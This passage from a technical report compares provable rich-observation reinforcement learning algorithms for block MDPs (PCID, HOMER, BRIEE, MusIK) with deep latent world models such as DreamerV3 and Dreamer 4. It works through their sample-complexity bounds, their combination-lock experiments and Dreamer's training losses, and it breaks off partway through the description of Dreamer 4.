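# Provable rich-observation algorithms and deep latent world models: the gap between them and what it means for safety guarantees

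## Observations, latent states and what a learning guarantee is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The observations are often images. A simple process underlies these images, which contain far more information than the agent needs. For example, a warehouse robot's camera delivers millions of pixel values, but what happens when the robot drives forward depends mostly on its position and the direction it faces.

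An agent can exploit this by learning to compress each image into a small summary, the latent state, and to predict how its actions change that summary. The compression and prediction together make up a latent world model, which lets the agent try out plans without moving. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would use a world model to prove that a system stays within safe limits. Anyone who relies on a learned model, even if they rely on it less heavily, has to ask whether it matches the underlying process and what proof or evidence supports the answer. Over the past decade, one group of researchers has proved theorems about this kind of learning and tested the resulting algorithms mostly on small artificial tasks. Another group has trained large neural networks that play Atari games and mine diamonds in Minecraft, but has no comparable theorem.

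### Decision processes

Both groups describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the process got there. In the episodic version, which most of the theory uses, an episode lasts H steps and then the process starts afresh. H is the horizon. (The same word also serves for the number of steps that an agent predicts ahead with a learned model.)

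A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Because it depends partly on chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return. A policy's value function gives, for each state, the expected sum of rewards from that state to the end of the episode if the agent follows that policy. The optimal value, V⋆, is the highest value any policy can achieve.

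For tasks with no fixed end, or a very distant one, practitioners multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the usual conversion from a discount of γ to an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. The Minecraft agent Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) uses γ = 0.997, so its effective horizon is about 333 steps. A reward that far away counts for roughly 37% of its undiscounted value.

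### Encoders, decoders and latent dynamics

An observation can be much larger than the underlying state, as in Atari games. The console's 128 bytes of memory completely determine the state of the game (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*). The player sees only the screen, which is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

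An encoder is a learned map from observations to latent states. Latent dynamics are a learned rule that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Researchers model the dynamics in latent space because, according to *Biased Dreams* (2026), modelling them directly in the space of images is impractical.

The two literatures use opposite words for the first of these parts, the map from observations to latent states. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, call it a "decoding function", because in their picture the environment has encoded its state in an image and the agent decodes it. In Dreamer 4, the "encoder" does this mapping by compressing the video frame, and the "decoder" is a second network that rebuilds the frame from the compressed version. Usage also varies among theorists, and *Multistep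 Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) says "encoder". This report uses "encoder" for the map from observations to latent states, whatever word the original theorem uses, and "reconstruction network" for the part that turns a latent state back into an image. The algorithms of Du and colleagues have no reconstruction network.

### The block MDP

Most of the theorems concern a kind of environment that Du and colleagues named the block MDP. It has a finite number m of hidden states and a finite set of actions. A transition rule p(s′ | s, a) moves the hidden state, and an emission rule q(x | s) produces an observation x from the hidden state s. The number of possible observations may be infinite. The block MDP's distinguishing condition is that no observation can come from two different hidden states. The observations therefore fall into m separate blocks, one for each state, and a perfect encoder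 φ exists that maps every observation to the state that produced it.

It follows that the observations themselves form an MDP, with the transition rule

P(x′ | x, a) = p(φ(x′) | φ(x), a) · q(x′ | φ(x′)).

φ maps the current image to its hidden state, the action moves that state to a new one, and the next image is drawn from the new state. The current image therefore affects the next one only through φ. In Steier's version of the definition, the reward also depends on the image only through φ, so the hidden state is all an agent needs to act well. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) lets the reward depend on the image itself, so the best action may depend on details that φ discards.

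*Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a robot whose location and orientation determine what its camera and lidar can register. The block MDP definition allows a lot of irrelevant variation. The light may change, dust may drift past the lens, and the agent may never see the same image twice. But no two places may look the same, so a building with two identical corridors is not a block MDP if the robot has only its current view to go on.

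An agent that knew φ would face an ordinary MDP with m states, which theorists know how to solve. The agent instead starts with a set Φ of candidate encoders, for instance all settings of the weights in a neural network of some fixed shape, and the theorems assume that Φ contains the perfect one. Finding it is difficult because, as *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains, the agent needs an accurate encoder to explore the hidden states but must explore them to learn one.

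### When one image does not reveal the state

Without the block condition, the environment becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Hausknecht and Stone illustrate the difference with Pong. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so a player who sees only one frame cannot tell where to put the paddle. Four consecutive frames provide enough information. Hausknecht and Stone report that none of the 49 Atari games in a standard test set could be identified as partially observable once the agent has the last four frames. To study partial observability, they had to create it, using a version of Pong that blanks the screen at random half of the time.

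Under partial observability, the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that for any learning algorithm there is a POMDP with only 2H hidden states in which the algorithm needs on the order of Kᴴ/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, where K is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With four actions and twenty steps, Kᴴ alone is about a trillion. The problem is this hard even with deterministic transitions and very few distinct observations, because the agent gets almost no feedback until the end and has to try the paths one by one. Du and colleagues admit that the block condition looks severe and defend it with this result. The result does show that a guarantee covering the worst case needs some restriction of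 this kind, but it doesn't show whether real tasks come anywhere near the worst case.

Practitioners instead give the encoder a memory. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes how PlaNet and Dreamer, two deep-learning systems, treat the task as a POMDP and compute a running belief about the hidden state from the whole history of observations and actions. By contrast, the encoder in a block MDP theorem takes a single observation as input.

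The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because one can treat the recent history as the observation. Misra and colleagues do this in their Minecraft illustration, where the observation is the history of every image so far and the hidden states form a grid. This works when the history determines the hidden state. It fails for parts of the state that the agent has not yet seen, such as what lies behind an unopened door, and games such as Minecraft have many of these.

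### What a PAC guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee for reinforcement learning has two parameters, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. In the form that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is at least V⋆ − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most n(ε, δ) episodes. The function n is the sample complexity. For the result to count as efficient, n must be polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the horizon, 1/ε, and the logarithms of 1/δ and of the number of candidate functions.

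The δ allows for the chance that a finite amount of experience is unrepresentative. The guarantee holds for every environment that meets the assumptions, including the hardest one, but does not apply if the assumptions fail. It concerns the value of the final policy, not the correctness of the model. Some theorems give guarantees about exploration instead. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) ask for a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every hidden state with nearly the highest probability any policy could achieve.

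A small calculation shows why it matters which quantities appear in n. When the agent sees the states directly, Steier gives the best possible sample complexity as about S·A·H³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. With four actions, ten steps and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible return, each state requires about 4,000 episodes, so a task with 50 states needs about 200,000.

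Suppose instead that the agent treats every distinct image as a separate state. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, for which the same formula gives 5 × 10³³ episodes. At a million episodes per second, that would take more than ten billion times the age of the universe. For a raw Atari screen, the number of possible images has about 70,800 digits. Most of those images never occur in any game, but an algorithm that treats images as unrelated labels gains only a little from this, because the images that do occur rarely repeat exactly. Du and colleagues note that without further structure, the dependence on the number of observed states is unavoidable.

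Rohatgi and Foster summarise that in a block MDP, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders, but does not depend on the size of the observation space. Because of the logarithm, a much larger set of candidates requires relatively few extra samples. Suppose each new piece of data rules out a wrong encoder with probability one in ten. The chance that a wrong encoder survives 200 of them is below one in a billion, so among a million wrong encoders, most likely none is left. With a trillion wrong encoders, the same confidence requires only about 130 more pieces of data.

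A polynomial bound limits how fast the number of episodes grows, but that number can still be enormous. The 2016 bound of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is M·K²·H⁶/ε³ times the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, where M is the number of hidden states at each step and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. For the task above, with M = 50 and a million candidates, this gives about 10¹³ episodes before constants, compared with 200,000 when the states are visible. That is too many for a practical training budget, but the bound is still useful because it rules out exponential growth.

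A bound in terms of the number of hidden states, m, also helps only when m is small, and m is not small in a world of many independent objects. A robot with 10,000 possible positions and eight headings has 80,000 states, which is manageable. Adding ten boxes that can each stand in a hundred places raises the count above 10²⁴. Hausknecht and Stone estimate that a typical Atari game has millions of states.

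Sample complexity counts experience but not computing time. The first algorithms for block MDPs had to go through the candidate functions one at a time, which is impractical when the candidates are neural networks. Later algorithms assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves some standard learning problem.

### The two lines of research

Work on provable rich-observation algorithms began in 2016, when Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this form, but it required deterministic transitions and a search through every candidate. In 2019 Du and colleagues defined the block MDP and learned the encoder explicitly, and later that year Misra and colleagues weakened the assumptions further. Much of the work has come from Microsoft Research and the universities around it. By 2025 Rohatgi and Foster were studying which subroutines such an algorithm needs. The experiments have stayed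 small, mostly using gridworlds and combination locks, in which only one long sequence of actions leads to the reward.

The deep-learning line took its test bed from Mnih and colleagues, whose 2013 agent learned Atari games from pixels without a model of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber brought learned models to prominence in 2018 by showing that an agent can train entirely inside a simulation it has learned, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *World Models*. MuZero and the first Dreamer followed in 2019. The third Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-built sequence of easier tasks. In 2025 Dreamer 4 learned to collect them from recorded play alone, although the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. None of these systems came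 with a bound on how much data it would need or how far its policy might fall short of the optimal one. Steier concludes that PAC guarantees are "largely absent" for neural networks as practitioners train them.

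## How the provable algorithms work and what they were tested on

The agent needs an encoder to explore, but it also needs to explore to train the encoder. It can do both by working through the episode one step at a time. Suppose it has a policy cover for step h, a set of policies that together reach every latent state at that step. It runs these policies, takes one random action after each, and stores the images that follow. It then uses this data to train an encoder for step h+1 on a prediction task. The encoder distinguishes the latent states at that step, so the agent can find a policy for reaching each one. These policies form the cover for step h+1, and the procedure repeats until the end of the episode.

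None of this uses the task's reward. Once the agent has a cover for every step, it can gather data everywhere and find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. The algorithms differ mainly in their prediction task.

### PCID

Du and colleagues called their version PCID, for "policy cover via inductive decoding". It assumes that every episode starts in the same latent state. If there are M latent states at each step and K actions, PCID moves from step h to step h+1 as follows.

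1. The agent picks a policy at random from the cover for step h, follows it, and takes a random action. It records the latent state it left (as labelled by the encoder for step h), the action and the next image. It does this many times.
2. It fits a function, such as a neural network, that takes the new image and predicts which of the MK pairs of previous state and action led there. The target is a list of MK numbers, with a 1 for the true pair and 0 elsewhere, and the fit minimises the squared error.
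3. It groups images whose predicted lists are close together. Each group is a latent state at step h+1, and the new encoder assigns an image to the nearest group.
4. It runs the same policies again and estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
5. It plans backwards through these probabilities to find, for each new latent state, the policy most likely to reach it.

The second step works because a least-squares prediction settles on the average of its targets, and the average of zeros and ones is a probability. For an image from latent state s′, the entry for the pair (s, a) therefore approaches

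b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) · ν(s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã) · ν(s̃, ã),

where ν(s, a) is the share of the data in which the agent left state s by action a, and the sum runs over all pairs. The right-hand side depends on the latent state but not on the particular image, so light and dust drop out.

For example, suppose the agent is in room A or room B and can go left or right. Going left from A or right from B leads to the kitchen, and the other two moves lead to the hall. If all four moves are equally common in the data, every picture of the kitchen gets the list (½, 0, 0, ½) and every picture of the hall gets (0, ½, ½, 0). But if each move were equally likely to lead to the kitchen or the hall, pictures of both would get (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and PCID would merge the kitchen and the hall into one state. Du and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the absolute differences between the lists of any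 two latent states add up to at least a margin γ. Deterministic transitions always give the largest possible margin, 2.

PCID learns both parts of a latent world model, an encoder and transition probabilities, and its analysis bounds the error of each. With high probability, the encoder misidentifies at most a small fraction ε_f of the images from each latent state, and the estimated transition probabilities have a total error of at most ε_p for every latent state and action. If the reward depends only on the latent state, a policy planned in this model loses at most about H(ε_f + ε_p) in return. The main theorems for the three later algorithms concern the policies they find, not the accuracy of latent dynamics.

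### HOMER

Misra and colleagues removed the margin assumption and the fixed start. Their algorithm, HOMER, keeps the step-by-step order but trains a classifier to recognise genuine transitions. The agent collects two transitions, each made up of an image, an action and the next image. On the toss of a coin, it either keeps the first transition intact or replaces its last image with the last image of the other. The classifier has to tell which happened. Its best possible answer is

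p(s′ | s, a) / (p(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′)),

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs among the next states in the data. If an action always leads to a state that makes up a third of arrivals, the answer is ¾. If it never leads there, the answer is 0.

Each image reaches the classifier only through an encoder with a limited number of possible outputs. The encoder for the later image learns to group images with the same past, meaning the same states and actions lead to them in the same proportions. The encoder for the earlier image learns to group images with the same future. Misra and colleagues call two images "kinematically inseparable" if they share both.

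Grouping images by a shared past is enough for exploration, because a policy that is best at reaching one image in the group is also best at reaching the others. HOMER therefore creates an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a given group and trains a policy to collect it, starting with the last action and working back. It cannot just add one action to an existing policy, because the best route to a later state may pass through a random mixture of intermediate states that no existing policy was trained to reach. HOMER's policies also act on the raw image instead of the group label, so they can take different actions in two latent states that the encoder has merged, whereas PCID's policies always take the same action in both.

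Misra and colleagues also found counterexamples showing that simpler prediction tasks can fail. Predicting only the last action can merge states that the agent needs to visit separately. An autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it, can miss the state altogether. In their example, the observation is a string of bits in which the first bit gives the state and the others are coin flips. An encoder that can keep only one bit rebuilds the string just as well by keeping a coin flip as by keeping the state, and keeping a coin flip works better if one state is more common than the other. These are worst cases and, as Misra and colleagues say, do not show that such methods fail in practice.

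### BRIEE and MusIK

HOMER's guarantee still requires each latent state to be reachable by some policy with probability at least η. The user has to supply a lower bound on η, but nobody can check the reachability condition in an unknown environment. If a state turns up once in a billion episodes even under the best policy, the data contain almost no images of it, and mistakes about it could spread to later steps.

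Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, removed it with an algorithm called BRIEE, which also drops the step-by-step order. In each round the agent runs its current policy, adds the data to a separate store for each step, and retrains all the encoders. The training is adversarial. A second network searches for a function of the next image whose average value can't be predicted from the current encoder's output. The encoder is then retrained until its output can be used to predict that function and all the earlier ones, and training stops when the search finds no more such functions. To explore, BRIEE adds to the reward a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given latent state. It plans for the reward and the bonus together, so it can follow helpful rewards where HOMER would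 first explore everything.

Because of its adversarial training, BRIEE's bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by 16. At the best possible rate, 1/ε², halving the error would multiply the bound by only 4. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) achieves that rate without assuming reachability. Its algorithm, MusIK, returns to the step-by-step order and learns to predict which action the agent took, given the image the agent acted on and an image from one or more steps later.

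If the agent chose the action uniformly at random, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) / Σ P(s′ | s, ã),

where s′ is now the later state and the sum runs over all actions ã. Say there are two actions, and the agent goes on to reach s′ with probability 0.6 after one of them and 0.2 after the other. In hindsight the first action has probability 0.75. The action that looks most likely in hindsight is always the one most likely to lead to s′, so a network trained on this task also shows the agent how to get there. To avoid assuming reachability, Mhammedi and colleagues allow the cover to ignore latent states that no policy reaches with probability ε or more, and prove that the resulting errors do not build up over the episode.

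According to Zhang and colleagues, *Provably Efficient Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Using Unsupervised Learning* (Feng et al., 2020) assumes an oracle that can recover the latent states from the observations. It therefore leaves to a subroutine the problem that PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK have to solve themselves.

### The bounds and their assumptions

In the table, M is the number of latent states at each step, S the total across all steps, K the number of actions and H the number of steps. L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and η is the highest achievable probability of reaching the hardest-to-reach state. The formulas show the leading terms without constants and minor logarithmic factors.

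| Algorithm | Episodes | What ε measures | Conditions on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | H · [M⁴K⁴H·L / (ε·η³γ²) + M²KH² / (η·ε²)] | Shortfall in the probability of reaching each state | Fixed start, η > 0, γ > 0 |
| PCID, deterministic version | M²K²H·L | No ε: the cover reaches every state with certainty | Fixed start, deterministic transitions |
| HOMER | S⁸K⁴H/η³ + L · (S⁶KH/η³ + S⁵KH⁴/η² + S²KH³/ε²) | Shortfall in return | η > 0 |
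| BRIEE | M⁸K¹⁴H⁹·L / ε⁴ | Shortfall in return | None |
| MusIK | K²S¹⁰H⁴ · (KS³ + L) / ε² | Reaching probability below which the cover may ignore a state | None |

HOMER's cover reaches every latent state with at least half the highest possible probability, while MusIK's reaches each state it does not ignore with at least a quarter of it.

All five bounds assume the block condition. They also assume realisability, which means that the set of candidate functions contains the right one. HOMER's bound requires this for its policies as well as its encoders. Using a larger neural network can make realisability more plausible, but it increases L, and the user still cannot confirm that realisability holds.

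Finally, the theorems assume oracles that solve each training problem exactly. PCID's oracle does least-squares regression. HOMER's oracles fit the classifier and choose the best policy for a batch of data, BRIEE's solves the adversarial training problem between the two networks, and MusIK's fits a model of the actions by maximum likelihood. The experiments replace the oracle with gradient descent whenever the model is a neural network, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

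The exponents in these bounds are not meant to predict how many samples the algorithms need in practice. Misra and colleagues did not try to optimise theirs, and Mhammedi and colleagues describe their bound's dependence on S, K and H as loose.

### A lock with four actions

The standard test for these algorithms is the combination lock. The lock that Du and colleagues used has H levels, each with two good latent states and one bad one, and the agent has four actions. In a good state, one action leads to the first good state of the next level, another leads to the second, and the other two lead to the bad state, from which the agent cannot return to a good state. The two actions that lead to good states are chosen at random for each state, and in the stochastic version they swap destinations 10% of the time. The agent can earn a reward only in a good state at the last level, where two of the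 four actions give a reward of 1 with probability ½, so the optimal value is 0.5. An agent that acts at random has a 2⁻ᴴ chance of getting every choice right, which is about one in a million for 20 levels.

This lock is simple enough that its PCID bound can be calculated. With M = 3, K = 4 and H = 20, the stochastic version has η = 0.9 and γ = 1.6. The theorem holds only when ε is below roughly η³γ/(M⁴K³H), which is about 0.00001 here, so even a user who would accept a crude cover has to collect enough episodes for this accuracy. If every hidden constant is 1, the term for estimating the transition probabilities is about 10¹⁴ episodes per level. In the experiments, the best setting for a stochastic lock of this length used 300 episodes per level.

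The deterministic theorem comes much closer to practice, giving a total of about 40,000 episodes for the same M, K and H and a million candidate functions. The enormous figure therefore comes mostly from how the proof controls errors when transitions are random, and is a poor measure of how hard the lock is.

Du and colleagues tested PCID with two kinds of observation. In the Bernoulli lock, the agent receives H + 3 bits. Three mark the latent state and the rest are coin flips, so a linear function can recover the state exactly. In the Gaussian lock, the agent receives the same three-number code with random noise added to every entry, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The noise violates the block condition because two latent states can produce the same observation.

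PCID's two competitors had direct access to the latent state. One was ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state and sometimes acts at random to explore. The other was an optimistic form of Q-learning with a near-optimal guarantee, and Du and colleagues did not expect any algorithm to beat it. Each algorithm had 100,000 episodes, and a lock counted as solved when the running average reward reached 0.25, half the optimum. The results are medians over 25 runs, using the best settings for each lock and length. Du and colleagues set PCID's number of clusters to three, the true number of latent states. In a separate test, PCID failed when they set this number too low, but setting it too high did little harm.

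Ordinary Q-learning could not solve locks of 15 or more levels in the time allowed, even with access to the latent state. On the Bernoulli lock, PCID needed roughly five times as many episodes as the optimistic algorithm at every length. Its episode count grew almost in proportion to the number of levels, better than the theory predicts. A 50-level run with a neural network took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

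Noise hurt PCID's performance. With linear functions and σ = 0.3, it failed on the stochastic Gaussian lock at 40 levels. With neural networks, it failed at 30 levels, whether or not the transitions were random. Misread observations may explain why it failed on the longest locks. By a rough calculation, an encoder that picks the nearest of the three clean codes misreads just under 2% of observations at σ = 0.3, so about half of all 40-level episodes contain at least one error. At σ = 0.1, such errors almost never occur, and PCID did about as well as on the Bernoulli lock.

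### The hundred-step lock

Misra and colleagues built a harder version called the diabolical combination lock. It has ten actions and again two good states and one bad state at each step. In each good state only one action is correct, and it leads to either good state at the next step with equal probability. Any other action puts the agent in the bad state for the rest of the episode. The correct action in the last good state gives a reward of 1. Moving from a good state to the bad one has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 0.1, and these small rewards lead a short-sighted agent away from the correct actions.

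An agent that acts at random picks the correct action with probability 1/10 at each step, so its chance of opening the lock over 100 steps is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Memorising a sequence of actions does not help either, because chance decides which of the two good states comes next and they usually need different actions, so the agent has to read its observations. In the 100-step lock, each observation is a list of 128 numbers, made by encoding the latent state and the step, adding Gaussian noise, and mixing the entries with a fixed matrix.

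Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with PPO and A2C, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms. They counted a lock as solved if the algorithm found a policy with at least half the optimal value within 10 million episodes. Neither PPO nor A2C solved any tested lock longer than 3 steps. Both did better with random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict another's output and rewards the agent for observations where the prediction is poor, since those are probably new. With RND, they solved locks of up to 25 steps but failed at 50 and 100. HOMER solved every tested length up to 100.

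PCID failed at every length. The correct action leads to either good state with equal probability, so the two states have identical pasts and the margin γ is zero. HOMER's encoder for the later image has nothing to distinguish them by either, but HOMER's policies act on the raw observations, so they can still choose a different action in each state.

Zhang and colleagues found that BRIEE also solved the lock at up to 100 steps, with fewer episodes than HOMER. They took the HOMER and RND figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those algorithms, and at 50 and 100 steps they started BRIEE with 10,000 episodes of random play. Mhammedi and colleagues, who reused the published figures for BRIEE and HOMER, report that MusIK performs similarly to both on short locks but needed just over a third as many episodes at 100 steps. Their implementation builds policies for later steps by extending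 those for earlier ones, a shortcut that works on the lock but not in block MDPs generally. HOMER's implementation tries a similar shortcut and falls back on the full search if it fails.

These results are far better than the bounds guarantee. A 100-step lock has about 300 latent states, and each good state is reachable with probability at most ½. Putting S = 300, K = 10, H = 100 and ε = ½ into MusIK's bound gives about 6 × 10⁴³ episodes, ignoring constants, while HOMER succeeded with fewer than 10⁷. The bound is far smaller than the 10¹⁰⁰ episodes random search would need, but for locks shorter than about 37 steps it is larger than the number for random search.

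Zhang and colleagues also examined what BRIEE's encoder had learned on a 25-step lock by averaging its outputs over 50 observations of each latent state. At most steps the encoder identified all three states almost perfectly. At steps 10 and 20 it did not separate the two good states, although the agent had solved the task. The two good states had the same correct action at both of these steps, so they led to the same next states and the agent did not need to distinguish them. With ten actions, this should happen by chance at about one step in ten.

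HOMER also merged identically behaving states at step 8 of a 100-step lock, and Misra and colleagues found only one step at which it merged states that behaved differently. Merging identically behaving states does not reduce the reward the agent can collect. But at the two steps where BRIEE merged the good states, its encoder's output cannot be used to tell which of them the agent was in.

### What a lock leaves out

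A lock tests long-range exploration separately from other difficulties. The agent gets no useful signal until it has made every choice correctly, so an algorithm fails if it has no systematic way to reach new states, however well it learns from the data it has. The results are strong evidence that the step-by-step recipe and BRIEE's bonuses solve this problem, and that popular deep-learning methods of the time did not.

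The observations are much easier to decode than images. In the hundred-step lock, each observation is 128 numbers, produced by applying a fixed linear map to a noisy code for the latent state, and HOMER and BRIEE both used linear encoders. A linear map can't recover the state of an Atari game from its screen. The lock also has only three latent states per step, and the experiments don't test how the number of episodes needed grows with the number of latent states. The theorems' bounds on the number of episodes grow with the eighth power or higher of the number of latent states.

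The locks test approximate decodability only through Gaussian noise. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that this noise means the diabolical lock is not strictly a block MDP, so the theorems do not cover the task on which the algorithms did best. Zhang and colleagues went a little further with a 30-step lock in which each observation determines only a probability for each latent state. On that lock, BRIEE matched an algorithm given the correct features in advance, while PPO with the RND bonus failed completely. In all these tests, the uncertainty comes from random noise in a simple encoding of the latent state. None tests partial observability, where the observation leaves out some information about the state entirely.

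The competitors, PPO and A2C, learn policies directly, without a model of the environment. None of these papers includes a test of an agent like MuZero or Dreamer on the lock, so they do not show how well an agent with a learned latent model and a good exploration bonus would do there.

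## How Dreamer and MuZero learn and use a latent model

PCID, HOMER and MusIK finish learning the encoder for one step of the episode before they start on the next. Dreamer and MuZero train on all steps at once, by gradient descent on batches of recorded experience, and in most versions the agent keeps adding new experience during training. Dreamer's latent state has to hold enough information to rebuild the image, while MuZero's only has to predict rewards, values and good moves.

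### Dreamer's latent state

DreamerV3, the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, splits the latent state into two parts. The first, h, is the model's memory, a list of numbers that a recurrent neural network updates at every step. The second, z, is a code that the model samples from probabilities computed by the encoder. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the first Dreamer used Gaussian codes, and DreamerV2 replaced them with categorical variables. In the configuration listed in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), z has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. That allows about 10⁴⁸ codes, not counting h, whereas PCID used three latent states per step on its lock.

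At step t, when the image xₜ arrives, the model works as follows.

1. The recurrent network updates the memory from the previous latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The dynamics predictor computes a probability for each possible code from the memory alone, p(zₜ | hₜ), without the new image.
3. The encoder computes its own probabilities from the memory and the image, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), and the model draws zₜ from them.
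4. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ. The reconstruction network uses them to rebuild xₜ.

The encoder also receives the memory h, which can hold the ball's earlier positions in Pong, so it can work from a single frame. To predict ahead without images, the model draws its codes from the dynamics predictor instead of the encoder.

The loss at each step has three parts:

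L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred is small when the model gives high probability to the image, reward and continuation that actually occurred. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's probabilities q differ from the dynamics predictor's probabilities p, and is zero if they are identical. The stop-gradient, sg, means that training treats the term in brackets as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, while L_rep, which has a tenth of L_dyn's weight, moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict.

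Predictability alone would be a bad goal, because an encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable but useless by giving every image the same one. The reconstruction loss discourages this. The floor of 1 in the last two formulas also helps, by switching off the two losses they define once the divergence falls below 1. But the floor also limits how accurate L_dyn can make the predictions. Suppose an action has only one possible outcome, and the encoder always gives that outcome the same code. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to this code. It falls below 1 once that probability exceeds about 37%, and L_dyn then stops improving the prediction.

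Misra and colleagues' counterexample showed that an encoder limited to one bit can reconstruct images well and still miss the state. Dreamer's latent code can hold far more information, and reconstruction works well for it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that, across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss and much less on letting reward and value predictions shape the latent state.

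Dreamer can also learn without reconstruction. *MuDreamer* instead predicts values and the action taken between one observation and the next. This action prediction resembles MusIK's task, but covers only one step. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which presents another variant without reconstruction, MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and simulated robot control, and better when the training images had natural backgrounds.

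### Training on imagined rollouts

DreamerV3 uses its latent model to train two other networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return. Training starts from latent states from recorded experience and simulates 15 steps from each. The actor chooses the actions, and the model predicts the next latent states and rewards without needing to generate images.

For each imagined state, the algorithm computes a target called the λ-return:

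R = r + γ · c · [(1 − λ) · v′ + λ · R′]

Here r is the predicted reward, c indicates whether the episode continues, v′ is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state, and R′ is the λ-return from that state. At the last imagined state, R is the critic's estimate because there are no further rewards to add. With λ = 0, the target would use the critic's estimate after one step, while with λ = 1 it would add up all the imagined rewards and use the critic's estimate only at the last state. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95.

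The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than the critic predicted and lowers that of the others. Its training objective also includes a small bonus for keeping its choices random. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from the actor without looking ahead.

Fifteen steps last only three quarters of a second in Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps per second. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 and the same reward at every step, the first 15 steps would account for only about 4% of the discounted total. The critic has to estimate the rest, so DreamerV3 can pursue distant rewards without predicting a long sequence of latent states. The four Dreamer-style models that *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* compared in September 2026 still used 15 or 16 steps.

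DreamerV3 appeared in January 2023 and ran on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, using one graphics processor per agent. With 200 million frames per Atari game, it outperformed MuZero overall but scored lower in Breakout, with 384 against MuZero's 799. Both scored 0 in Pitfall, where a human player scored 6,464.

All ten of Dreamer's Minecraft agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, but at the end of training they obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The agents received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and the environment simplified crafting and block-breaking.

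### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learns from a fixed set of Minecraft recordings and never interacts with the game during training. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, including the video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The model has 2 billion parameters and trains in three phases.

The first phase trains the world model. An encoder and a reconstruction network learn to compress and rebuild video frames, often with much of the encoder's input hidden. Both are then frozen while a transformer learns the latent dynamics. DreamerV3 summarises the past in h, whereas the transformer has direct access to the latent states and actions of the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds.

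The transformer generates each new latent state by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it gradually. Diffusion models typically need 64 or more passes through the network, too slow for training an agent on imagined play. Dreamer 4 needs four, because of a training method that Hafner and colleagues call shortcut forcing. It mixes the true latent state z with noise ε,

z̃ = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · z,

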